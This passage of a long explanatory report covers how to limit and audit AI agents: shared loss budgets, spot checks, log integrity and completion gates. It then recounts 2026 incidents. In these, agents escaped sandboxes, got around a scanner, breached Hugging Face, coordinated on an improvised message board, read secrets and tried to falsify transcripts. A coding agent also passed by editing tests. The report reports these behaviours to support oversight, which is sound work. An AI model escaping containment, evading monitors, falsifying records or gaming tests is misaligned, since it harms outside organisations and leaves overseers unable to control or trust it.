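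Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the idea in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents at one company. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company wanted to risk no more than $250,000 in total. A sudden rise in a supplier's prices then gave all the agents a reason to buy at once. With separate limits for each agent, the company exceeded the $250,000 limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents, the factor was 48. The common budget kept every run within the company's limit.

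Stopping everything once losses reached the limit worked less well. Total losses slightly exceeded the limit even when the system learned of each loss immediately, and they reached 2.2 times the limit when it learned of them after a delay. By the time the system stopped the agents, they had already placed the orders.

The budget also blocked most purchases in the rush, letting through only 14%, and had little left for routine orders until it refilled. An attacker could therefore halt a company's work by spending the shared budget. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated a rogue workflow, an innocent one completed only 48% of its work. Limiting each workflow to 60% of the shared budget raised this to 89%.

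All of this depends on setting the charges correctly, as it did for Ethereum's gas. Losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs when Mohammadi and Bindschaedler halved the charges, and in 77% when attackers managed to pass off final transfers as refundable. Charges that were too high only blocked more purchases, which an operator would notice. The simulation used invented prices and losses, so it shows what such a budget could do with good estimates but not whether a company could obtain them.

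For the invoice agent, the weak point would be the record of when each account last changed. If someone edits the list of bank accounts without updating that record, the system counts only 5% of each payment to the fraudster as risk. The agent could then send 52 payments of €1,900, or €98,800 in total, while the ledger shows a risk of only €4,940.

The system adds up the charges as if each payment could go wrong independently, but one fraudulent instruction can affect many payments at once and make them all hard to recover. In the simulation, when a shared event reduced the recoverable part of each purchase from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, although the ledger showed no violation.

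Leaked information is even harder to price, because it has no obvious value in euros and nobody can take it back. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest separate budgets for losses that can't be converted into money. The company could, for instance, set a budget of zero for messages containing confidential data. But the system has to recognise such a message to count it against that budget. If it charged the same amount for every message instead, a charge high enough to stop the leak would also stop the agent from asking suppliers about missing order numbers. The system could use sensitivity labels like Tether's to distinguish the two kinds of message, if it tracks the labels correctly from the file to the message.

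## Auditing what agents produce, from volunteer computing to 2026

A budget limits how much an agent can lose in a day, but the losses continue until somebody notices them, usually by examining the agent's output. Examining all of it can take as long as redoing the work, so an auditor has to decide how much to check.

Volunteer computing projects had the same problem in the late 1990s. SETI@home split radio telescope recordings into small pieces and sent them to hundreds of thousands of volunteers' home computers, which searched them for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. The project didn't control these machines. Some returned wrong results because of faulty hardware, and some volunteers claimed credit for work they hadn't done.

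### Voting and spot checks

Sarmenta (2002), in *Sabotage-tolerance mechanisms for volunteer computing systems*, looked for ways to protect such projects from volunteers who submit wrong results on purpose. The traditional method is voting. The project gives each piece of work to several volunteers and accepts an answer once *m* of them agree. If a share *f* of the volunteers are saboteurs who all give the same wrong answer, then, according to Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, the share of accepted results that are wrong is roughly:

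`(c × f)^m`

Here, *c* is between 1.7 and 4. If the project requires two matching answers and 1% of volunteers are saboteurs, about 0.03% of results are still wrong after voting, but if 20% are saboteurs, more than 10% are wrong. Voting also requires volunteers to do every piece of work at least twice, even if the project needs only a small reduction in errors.

Sarmenta's alternative is spot-checking. The project occasionally gives a volunteer a piece of work with a known answer. If the volunteer gets it wrong, the project discards everything they have submitted, has others redo it and, where possible, bars the volunteer from returning. One failed check can therefore remove many wrong results that nobody had examined. If a tenth of the pieces are checks, the computation takes about 11% longer, whereas voting at least doubles the time.

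Suppose each volunteer receives *n* pieces, a share *q* of them are checks, and a saboteur answers wrongly with probability *s*. The saboteur gets through one piece without failing a check with probability 1 − q × s, and through all *n* with probability (1 − q × s)^n. The project keeps only the survivors' results, so the share that are wrong is:

`s × f × (1 − q × s)^n / (1 − f + f × (1 − q × s)^n)`

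A clever saboteur will choose *s* to do the most damage. Sarmenta shows that even then the share of wrong results stays below roughly:

`f / (1 − f) × 1 / (q × n × e)`

The constant *e* is about 2.718. With 20% saboteurs, 50 pieces per volunteer and a check rate of 10%, this limit is 1.8%. The table shows the share of wrong results for these numbers at different values of *s*.

| How often a saboteur answers wrongly | Wrong results without checks | Wrong results with checks |
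|---|---|---|
| Always | 20% | 0.1% |
| Half the time | 10% | 0.9% |
| A fifth of the time | 4% | 1.7% |
| One time in twenty | 1% | 0.8% |

The project quickly catches saboteurs who always cheat, so those who cheat about a fifth of the time do the most damage. Spot checks also do little about occasional errors, since an AI agent that gets one invoice in twenty wrong will usually pass five checks in a row.

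Barring offenders also matters, because if saboteurs can leave after *l* pieces and return under a new name, the limit rises to roughly *f* / (*q* × *l*). For saboteurs who leave after ten pieces, the limit is 20%, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. A company that replaces a faulty agent with another that has the same model and instructions faces a similar problem, because the replacement has the same faults.

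Sarmenta also combined the two methods. The project estimates how likely each result is to be correct from how many volunteers agree on it and how many spot checks they have passed. It hands the piece out again until the estimate is high enough. In simulations with 200 volunteers, a fifth of them saboteurs, this cut wrong results to about one in a million. It took about three times as long as an unchecked computation, whereas voting alone would have taken more than 32 times as long as an unchecked one.

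These figures assume that saboteurs decide independently when to cheat. Three runs of the same language model may all misread an invoice the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated volunteers. A spot check also has to look like ordinary work. The company could put an invoice with a known error in the invoice agent's folder, but the result would mean little if the agent recognised the test and took extra care.

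### Rerunning a program from its trace

An auditor can also check how a host produced a result. *Distributed Execution with Remote Audit* describes a system for Java programs that has a high probability of catching a host that claims to have done work it didn't do.

Owners of mobile agents also worried that a host could tamper with a visiting agent, for example by deleting a competitor's lower price from its memory. *Cryptographic Traces for Mobile Agents* (Vigna, 1998) proposed a way to detect this. Each host records the steps the agent executes and any values the agent receives from outside. It then signs a hash of this record, so it can't substitute another one later without being detected. A suspicious owner requests the record and reruns the agent's program with the same outside values. If the second run takes different steps, the host did not execute the program correctly.

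This method misses attacks that arouse no suspicion. *A protocol to detect malicious hosts attacks by using reference states* (1999) therefore has the next host check every execution immediately. Tan and Moreau (2002), in *Certificates for Mobile Code Security*, have a trusted server check traces on the owner's behalf. Neither change detects a host that supplies a false price, because the check reruns the agent with the same false price.

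Rerunning works less well for language models, because the same input may produce a different reply. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, compared repeated runs of 948 questions under identical conditions, with the setting that should minimise randomness. One model's answers changed between right and wrong for 1% of its questions and another's for 8%, so a different result on the second run does not prove tampering.

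A harness can get around this by recording each of the model's replies as if it were an outside value. An auditor can then rerun the harness to confirm that it carried out the tool calls the model requested, but the rerun doesn't show whether the model should have requested them.

### How much a sample reveals

Most audits of finished work examine a random sample. Suppose an agent has produced 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are bad. The table gives the auditor's chance of finding at least one bad output.

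| Outputs audited | Auditor recognises every bad output | Auditor recognises 80% of bad outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 34% |
| 300 | 97% | 94% |

For *N* outputs, *b* of them bad, an auditor who examines *n* and recognises a share *r* of the bad ones has a chance of about:

`1 − (1 − r × n / N)^b`

The 94% is the chance of finding at least one bad output, not the share of bad outputs found. On average, an auditor who examines 300 outputs and recognises 80% of the bad ones among them finds 2.4 of the 10. To find the others, the auditor has to work out what caused the first error and search for other errors with the same cause. If the invoice agent paid one credit note as if it were a bill, the auditor should check every credit note it handled.

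Random sampling often misses a single serious error. If only one of the 1,000 outputs is bad, the same audit has a 24% chance of finding it. The company could instead examine every payment to a new or recently changed account and randomly sample the rest. The random sample is still useful because it may turn up a kind of error that nobody thought to look for.

### What a loss can reach before the audit finds it

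A budget and an audit together limit the total loss:

`maximum loss = cap per day × days until someone stops the agent`

If an agent can lose at most $500 a day and the company takes 14 days to find the fault and stop the agent, the loss can reach $7,000. Lowering the cap to $250 a day would halve that, and so would an audit that finds the fault in a week. The lower cap may interrupt honest work, and the faster audit takes more of the reviewers' time.

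Random sampling makes the delay before a fault is found unpredictable, so a company that plans for the average delay will sometimes lose far more than it expected. If each day's audit has a 10% chance of finding the fault, the company finds it after ten days on average, when the loss may have reached $5,000. But there is about a 5% chance that the fault is still undiscovered after 28 days, when the loss may have reached $14,000.

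One way to avoid this would be to release the next $500 only after someone has audited the previous day's work. The possible loss would then stay near $500 however slow the auditors were, but the agent would have to stop whenever they fell behind. The limit would hold only if the audit caught the fault, since an auditor who approves a bad payment also releases more money.

The formula covers only losses that count against the cap, so it sets no limit on the damage from a leaked list of bank accounts. Finding such a leak early still gives the suppliers more time to react.

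### What companies audit

An audit may examine any of the following, and each can look fine while another reveals a problem.

| What the auditor examines | Example for the invoice agent | A problem it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data about to leave | A message to a supplier | An incorrect report that stays inside the company |
| The finished product | The reconciliation report | A correct report from an agent that also read files it didn't need |
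| The claim that the task is complete | "All 40 invoices are reconciled" | A payment to the wrong account, if the claim concerns only the number of invoices |
| The trace | The record of files read, calls made and replies received | Anything the harness didn't record |

An audit of outgoing data, like a model's review of a pending action, happens before the harm. An auditor can examine the finished product later and compare it with outside evidence, such as the company's bank statement. A trace takes longest to read, but it can show how the agent reached its result.

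Suppose a company tests a coding agent on 100 tasks, and an automatic scorer passes 72 of the runs. The traces show that in 24 of those 72 runs, the agent cheated by changing the tests instead of fixing the program. Its success rate is 72% if the runs with cheating count as successes and 48% if they count as failures.

A run that tricks the scorer passes just as a run that solves the task does, so someone has to look at how the agent obtained its result.

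### Completion gates

An agent may claim that its task is complete when the evidence is weak or missing. If the harness accepts the claim, the next step may start from unfinished work. Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, describe a system in which agents can only propose that a task is complete:

1. The agent submits its claim with the evidence for it. The system also has a record of the task's goal and the criteria for success.
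2. A separate verifier compares the claim with the evidence. It can read both but can't change either.
3. If the evidence is sufficient, the system closes the task. If the evidence is weak or out of date, if nobody is responsible for the task, or if the verifier didn't run, the task stays open. Engineers call this "failing closed".
4. The system keeps the claim, the evidence and the decision for later audits.

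Suppose the invoice agent claims to have reconciled all 40 invoices. The verifier finds 40 invoices in the folder but only 39 lines in the report, so the task stays open and a named person or agent has to deal with the missing line. The corrected claim must then go through the gate again. The software that coordinates the agents can't change a report of "partial" to "complete".

Because the verifier has no write access, it can't add the missing line itself and then approve its own work. Misleading text in an invoice might still trick it into a wrong verdict, but couldn't make it send a payment.

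The results of Nguyen and Tran's case study don't show how well the gate works. Of 1,800 verifications with a known outcome, 1,791 succeeded, which could mean the agents' work was good or the verifier was lenient. The published records also don't show how many tasks ended without verification. Almost 98% of the records came from a single source, and only 17 events were from production use.

Nguyen and Tran also ran a second checker in "shadow mode", where its recommendations were recorded but not acted on. None of the 1,526 claims it marked safe was a false success, but only 2 of the 518 blocks it recommended were correct. They therefore kept the checker advisory. A gate that blocked work whenever the checker recommended it would hold up a lot of finished work.

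### The records an audit needs

A verifier can ask for more evidence during the task, but an auditor who arrives a month later has only the records that the system kept. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five questions that an auditor should be able to answer from those records. The last column applies them to the invoice agent.

| Question | What the record needs | Example of a gap |
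|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Each relevant action and its details | The log shows a payment request but not the account |
| In what context? | Refusals, retries, approvals and handovers | The log leaves out that a monitor refused the first attempt |
| Did the action comply with the rules? | Every fact that a rule depends on | A rule requires a clerk's approval, but the log has no place for approvals |
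| Who was responsible? | The chain from the user through the agents to the tool | The log names the agent that paid but not the one that gave it the task |
| Is the record trustworthy? | Protection against later changes | An administrator can edit old entries |

Context can change the meaning of an action. If the log shows only that the agent sent a payment, an auditor can't tell whether this was the first attempt or whether the agent had changed the details after a refusal. If the log has no refusal entry, there may have been no refusal, or nobody may have recorded it. Marking the start and end of each phase may help an auditor tell these cases apart.

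An auditor who checks a rule against a log may find "complied", "violated" or "undecidable". Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable if the log never includes a fact the rule requires, however many events the log contains. A company could keep millions of entries about payments and still be unable to tell whether a clerk approved them. It therefore makes sense to write the rules before deciding what to log.

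Nian and colleagues also distinguish four levels of protection for a log. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a sign. An append-only log prevents people from deleting or reordering entries, although nothing ties the entries together mathematically. In a hash-chained log, each entry comes with a hash calculated from its contents and the previous hash:

`hashₙ = H(entryₙ, hashₙ₋₁)`

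The function *H* calculates the hash, and even a small change to the text produces a different one. Suppose entry 17 records a payment of €1,900 and someone changes it to €900. The stored hash for entry 17 no longer matches, and if they replace it with a corrected hash, that hash doesn't match entry 18. Logs like this are "tamper-evident", meaning they reveal a change but don't prevent it.

Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash from entry 17 onwards or delete the most recent entries. The company can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to a system that the agent and its administrators can't alter. At the highest level, the logging system signs its entries with a secret key, and an outsider can check the signatures without trusting the system that stores the log. The agent must not have access to that key, or it could sign false entries.

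None of these levels makes an entry true. If a faulty tool reports that a payment succeeded, the log will faithfully preserve the error.

Tamper-evident logging can be fast. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking actions beforehand and keeping tamper-evident records added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. But only two of the existing approaches they surveyed offered tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. They also found that it is possible to partly recover information about who was responsible without the usual logs.

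### When the label doesn't match the trace

Few people read long traces in full, so programs often reduce them to labels such as "correct" or "verified". Adeniji and colleagues tested whether such labels match what the agent did. They gave eight models arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time. Because they knew every correct value, they could follow each error through the trace.

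Models often corrected an error without mentioning it. For example, the calculator might return 29 where the right value was 30, and the model would continue with 30. Claude Opus 4.8 did this in 57% of the cases where the program could tell which value the model used afterwards. A program that looks for a repeated calculation will label such a run "not verified", although the model avoided the error. The same program will label a run "verified" if the model is stuck in a loop repeating a calculation.

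One of the researchers then reviewed a selection of traces by hand. For 81 of them, the question of whether the model had verified a result had comparable answers from the program and the reviewer:

| | Reviewer: verified | Reviewer: not verified |
|---|---|---|
| Program: verified | 4 | 12 |
| Program: not verified | 2 | 63 |

They agreed on 67 traces, or 82.7%. That sounds respectable, but a program that always answered "not verified" would have agreed with the reviewer on 75 traces, or 92.6%, without detecting anything. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this by comparing the actual agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

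`κ = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)`

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. The program answered "verified" for 16 of the 81 traces and the reviewer for 6. If they had given these answers at random, they would have agreed on 75.8% of the traces on average. Kappa is therefore (0.827 − 0.758) / (1 − 0.758), or about 0.29. The program that always answers "not verified" has a kappa of 0.

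The reviewer chose which traces to examine and could see the program's labels, so this figure isn't an estimate for all traces. The researchers therefore asked two other people to judge 40 randomly chosen traces without seeing any labels. These two agreed on 30, which again gives a kappa of 0.29. People also disagree about what counts as verification, so the low agreement isn't due only to the program.

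They did agree on all 40 final answers. An auditor will probably get more reliable results from narrow questions, such as whether the agent checked the account number against the confirmed list before paying, than from asking whether it was careful.

Changing the program can also change the result. After the first review, Adeniji and colleagues improved the part of the program that traces how errors spread, and the number of errors it couldn't trace in the same runs of one model fell from 56 of 155 to 6. Technical failures can also distort the results. On a second set of chemistry tasks, one model scored 52% when the researchers counted failed connections and garbled tool calls as wrong answers, and 97% when they left those runs out.

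The chemistry tasks are closer to the invoice agent's work, because the models had to look up values they couldn't calculate. The models used a wrong value from the database in 681 of the 702 cases in which the program could tell. They repeated only 2 of 718 faulty lookups. Several models that had often rechecked the calculator's arithmetic never rechecked the chemistry numbers, which were harder to check mentally. An invoice agent that reads a wrong account number likewise has nothing to compare it with unless the company provides a second source. Its report may look normal, so an auditor would have to compare the account in the trace with an independent list.

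### How much people can review

Suppose a careful review takes ten minutes. Auditing 50 outputs a day then takes a little over eight hours, about one person's working day. Auditing 300 takes 50 hours, which requires more than six people. In the earlier example, auditing 300 outputs instead of 50 raises the chance of finding at least one of ten bad outputs from 34% to 94%, assuming each reviewer still recognises 80% of the bad outputs they review.

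Reviewing outputs faster may not help, because the result of the sampling formula depends on *r* × *n*, the share of bad outputs that reviewers recognise multiplied by the number of outputs they examine. A reviewer who examines twice as many outputs but recognises only half the share of bad ones has the same chance of finding one as before. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands the longer a session went on, which suggests that this is a real risk.

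Software can do narrow checks, such as comparing the report with the bank statement, and leave the unclear cases to people. But if a checker raises many false alarms, reviewing them uses up the time it should save. A person spending ten minutes per case would need about 86 hours to review the 518 blocks that Nguyen and Tran's second checker recommended, and would find 2 justified.

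## Summer and autumn 2026: how long unauthorised agent actions went unnoticed

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases in which their agents took unauthorised actions. The disclosures include some figures for how long these actions went unnoticed, but nearly all the figures come from the companies whose controls failed.

These cases show how long a well-equipped company can take to notice an agent's unauthorised actions. They don't show how often a customer's agent would misbehave, because most of these agents had not been admitted in the ordinary sense. They were models in training or under evaluation, some with the usual safeguards switched off.

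### A model paused during internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the case closest to an admitted agent, a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave employees limited access to the model, relying on prior evaluations, a sandbox, and controls that mostly checked one action at a time.

During one internal evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub. After about an hour, the model found a way out of the sandbox and posted them on GitHub. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants had already seen the result and later used it in their own entries.

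In another case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions. The model got around the scanner and told the user what it was doing. According to OpenAI, each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. Rules that keep no record of earlier actions have the same weakness.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that tracks the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session for the user to review. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the agent was allowed to kill, which failed only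 because it timed out.

OpenAI then restored limited access and, in July, reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. The replay is weak evidence because OpenAI designed the safeguards using failures from the same period of internal use. OpenAI doesn't say how long it took to notice the original failures.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The largest incident happened in July, while OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol available to customers had safeguards and instructions that the test versions lacked. OpenAI had also switched off the classifiers that normally block such work, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

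It relied instead on a sandbox without direct internet access. Agents could install software only through an internal package service, and they found a way through that service to the internet. From there they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July.

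OpenAI also gave access to investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

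OpenAI had received several warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found a message board, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run.

Heavy agent activity brought down the package service, and on 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt the service, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Incident-response leaders still didn't know what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that some could have triggered an earlier response.

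Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own systems. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its role when it heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

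The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and took over one of the machines the sandbox ran on. The formula for the maximum loss includes this period as well as the time before the alert, because it covers all the time until someone stops the agent.

By then the attack on Hugging Face was long over. It had wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why so many ended at once.

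### Other cases

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI did not learn of it until August. The dates alone don't show whether the agent was working for a user or being tested.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the evaluations were misconfigured and dated back to April. Anthropic may have known about the breaches for some of the three months between April and the disclosure, so that period can't be treated as the time they went unnoticed.

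In September, a model in training at OpenAI used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI had by then extended its monitoring to such runs. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped the run.

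| Unauthorised action | Setting | Who noticed first | Time until they noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon model posts results on GitHub | Evaluation during internal use | OpenAI | Unknown |
| Agents reach the internet, 26 May | Training | A team at OpenAI | Apparently short, exact time unknown |
| Agent accesses a Medicare portal, 18 June | Unknown | Unknown | 44 to 74 days until OpenAI learned of it |
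| Agents take control of OpenAI's package service, 26 June | Evaluation | OpenAI, after an outage | 9 days |
| Agents reach the internet again, 8 July | Evaluation | OpenAI | More than 11 days |
| Agents obtain secrets from Hugging Face, 11 July | Evaluation | Hugging Face | At most 5 days for Hugging Face, about 9 for OpenAI |
| Claude models breach three organisations, from April | Evaluation | Unknown | Unknown |
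| Model reaches the internet, September | Training | OpenAI's monitor | Within 15 minutes |

The delay in the second row is short if measured until somebody at the company saw the activity. The delay until someone acted on it was much longer, because OpenAI didn't take the package service offline until 5 July.

The table also omits any actions that nobody discovered. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

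### Records that nobody was reading

OpenAI had records of much of what its agents did and reasoned before the breach. It was already monitoring models' written reasoning, but mainly when employees used the models for coding, not in research runs. It searched the records of millions of runs only after the incident, and found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to it.

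OpenAI says the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded system. Business Today reports that the alert in this replay came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

The replay probably overstates how well the system works, because OpenAI built the system knowing what the July agents had done. The 30 minutes may also start from a later escape, since OpenAI's timeline shows the agents reaching the internet about 76 hours before they first obtained secrets from Hugging Face. The September case is better evidence because the monitor had to catch something new while it was happening, but it is a single case.

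Reading the records afterwards took a lot of work. The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 worth of free model access. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable.

The agents wrongly believed the automatic scorer would read their transcripts, and looked for ways to falsify them. METR found successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its scorers and monitors ultimately receive. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless OpenAI means a different log or a different kind of attempt.

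### Whether a cap would have helped

OpenAI's plan after the breach of Hugging Face contains no cap on spending or on the number of actions. The closest measure is a check on the volume of traffic over approved network connections. OpenAI doesn't claim that a cap would have prevented the breach or the long-horizon model's failures.

Its technical report contains some evidence on the question. OpenAI gave the agents different amounts of reasoning, some far beyond what its products allow, and those given more were more likely to use the message board. Task difficulty also mattered. Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model had ever solved.

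A lower cap might therefore have kept some agents off the board, but OpenAI didn't test this. A cap would also have worked against the purpose of the evaluation, which was to find out what the models could do with a lot of time. And it would have had to be tight, because the agents got from one Hugging Face server to administrator access on several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

OpenAI reports encouraging results for the safeguards it had left out. In early experiments, using the harness and instructions from Codex, its coding product, reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside their task to less than 1% of its former level. A second model that reviews tool calls in Codex would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. These results are preliminary and come from OpenAI itself, but they fit earlier evidence that the same model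 can behave very differently in another harness.

### Wider monitoring

OpenAI first responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, it announced in August. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold, then restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

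OpenAI also set deadlines for reacting to alarms. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects a problem, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, responders have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, responders had let the training run continue.

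Pausing agents after an hour can still be too late. On 11 July, the agents posted Hugging Face's credentials on their message board 26 minutes after first obtaining secrets from its servers. They didn't run their first command on the servers until about eleven hours later, so a pause after an hour would have been too late to stop them posting the credentials but early enough to prevent everything that followed.

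NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the system as it stood at the end of October. It resembles the arrangement in which cheap rules choose what a model reviews, with more stages:

1. Small classifiers look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. They are meant to catch as much as possible, even if many alarms are false.
2. A reviewing model reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool calls.
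3. If the reviewer is suspicious, an investigating agent examines the wider record and can run code to test what happened.
4. People receive the cases that may need intervention.

OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that passes the first stage. If the classifiers miss 20 pieces of harmful activity, this sample has about a 64% chance of including at least one. The most important training runs and employees' coding sessions all skip the first stage and go straight to the reviewer.

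The reviewer checks those runs and sessions at the end of each turn, or when the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. A long turn could therefore go unchecked for some time, and OpenAI is moving to checks at least every 30 minutes. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added 20% to the computation used by the models being monitored.

By 18 November, the monitoring covered all internal deployments that use tools and most other internal and external deployments, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This coverage was much wider than in July. In October, however, METR and Redwood Research reported that during a pilot review earlier in the year they had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this,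 according to The Straits Times.

### The September pause and the return to training

After the September incident, OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models. During the pause, it cut the training systems off from the internet and had teams of its own agents try to break out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated.

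OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that take more effort, which matters because the agents are known for their persistence.

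In November OpenAI was still holding back one finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic delayed the start of training for its own new models by six weeks but told TechCrunch that it had decided this independently of any safety incidents.

### Safety cases for training runs

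On 29 September, OpenAI proposed that developers should write a safety case for a training run. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough to go ahead. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the three parts of the proposal:

- Alignment: developers remove faulty tasks from the training data and avoid rewarding models for cheating.
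- Containment: they use models from the current training run to attack the sandbox and every service the model could reach, then close the gaps.
- Monitoring: they watch the run live, alert a person on call and automatically pause the run before it does harm.

The proposal also includes keeping transcripts in write-once storage, though this doesn't help if the agent falsifies the content before it is stored. Another recommendation is to hide the model's reasoning from the programs that grade it. Otherwise the model might learn to write reasoning that pleases the grader, which would make monitoring that reasoning less useful.

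A safety case is an admission check for a training run, but it also has to show that someone would notice an escape after the run starts and could stop it. OpenAI calls the approach an "aspirational north star" and concedes that safety cases for AI can't easily be as rigorous as those for aircraft. The September guidelines also covered only training by reinforcement learning, so they would not have applied directly to the long-horizon model, which failed in internal use, or to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were under evaluation. By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before its release.

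At the end of November, OpenAI proposed common limits on how capable a model may become before its developer shows that its safeguards are good enough. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. It did not specify who would enforce the limits.

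### What the EU AI Act requires

These measures are voluntary. The EU AI Act will make some monitoring compulsory for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Such a system must automatically record events throughout its life, and both its provider and the organisation using it must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The provider must also collect and analyse data on how the system performs once it is in use, which the Act calls post-market monitoring.

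The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices would probably not count as high-risk, so the company might never have these duties.

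The Act would also have done little about most of the year's incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market. Separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and require providers to track and report serious incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's procedures under these rules to its released models and, in some cases, to models used only internally, where the risk is that they get around oversight.

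The provider of a high-risk system will normally have to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, so a provider that takes two months to discover what its agent did will still have the full 15 days.
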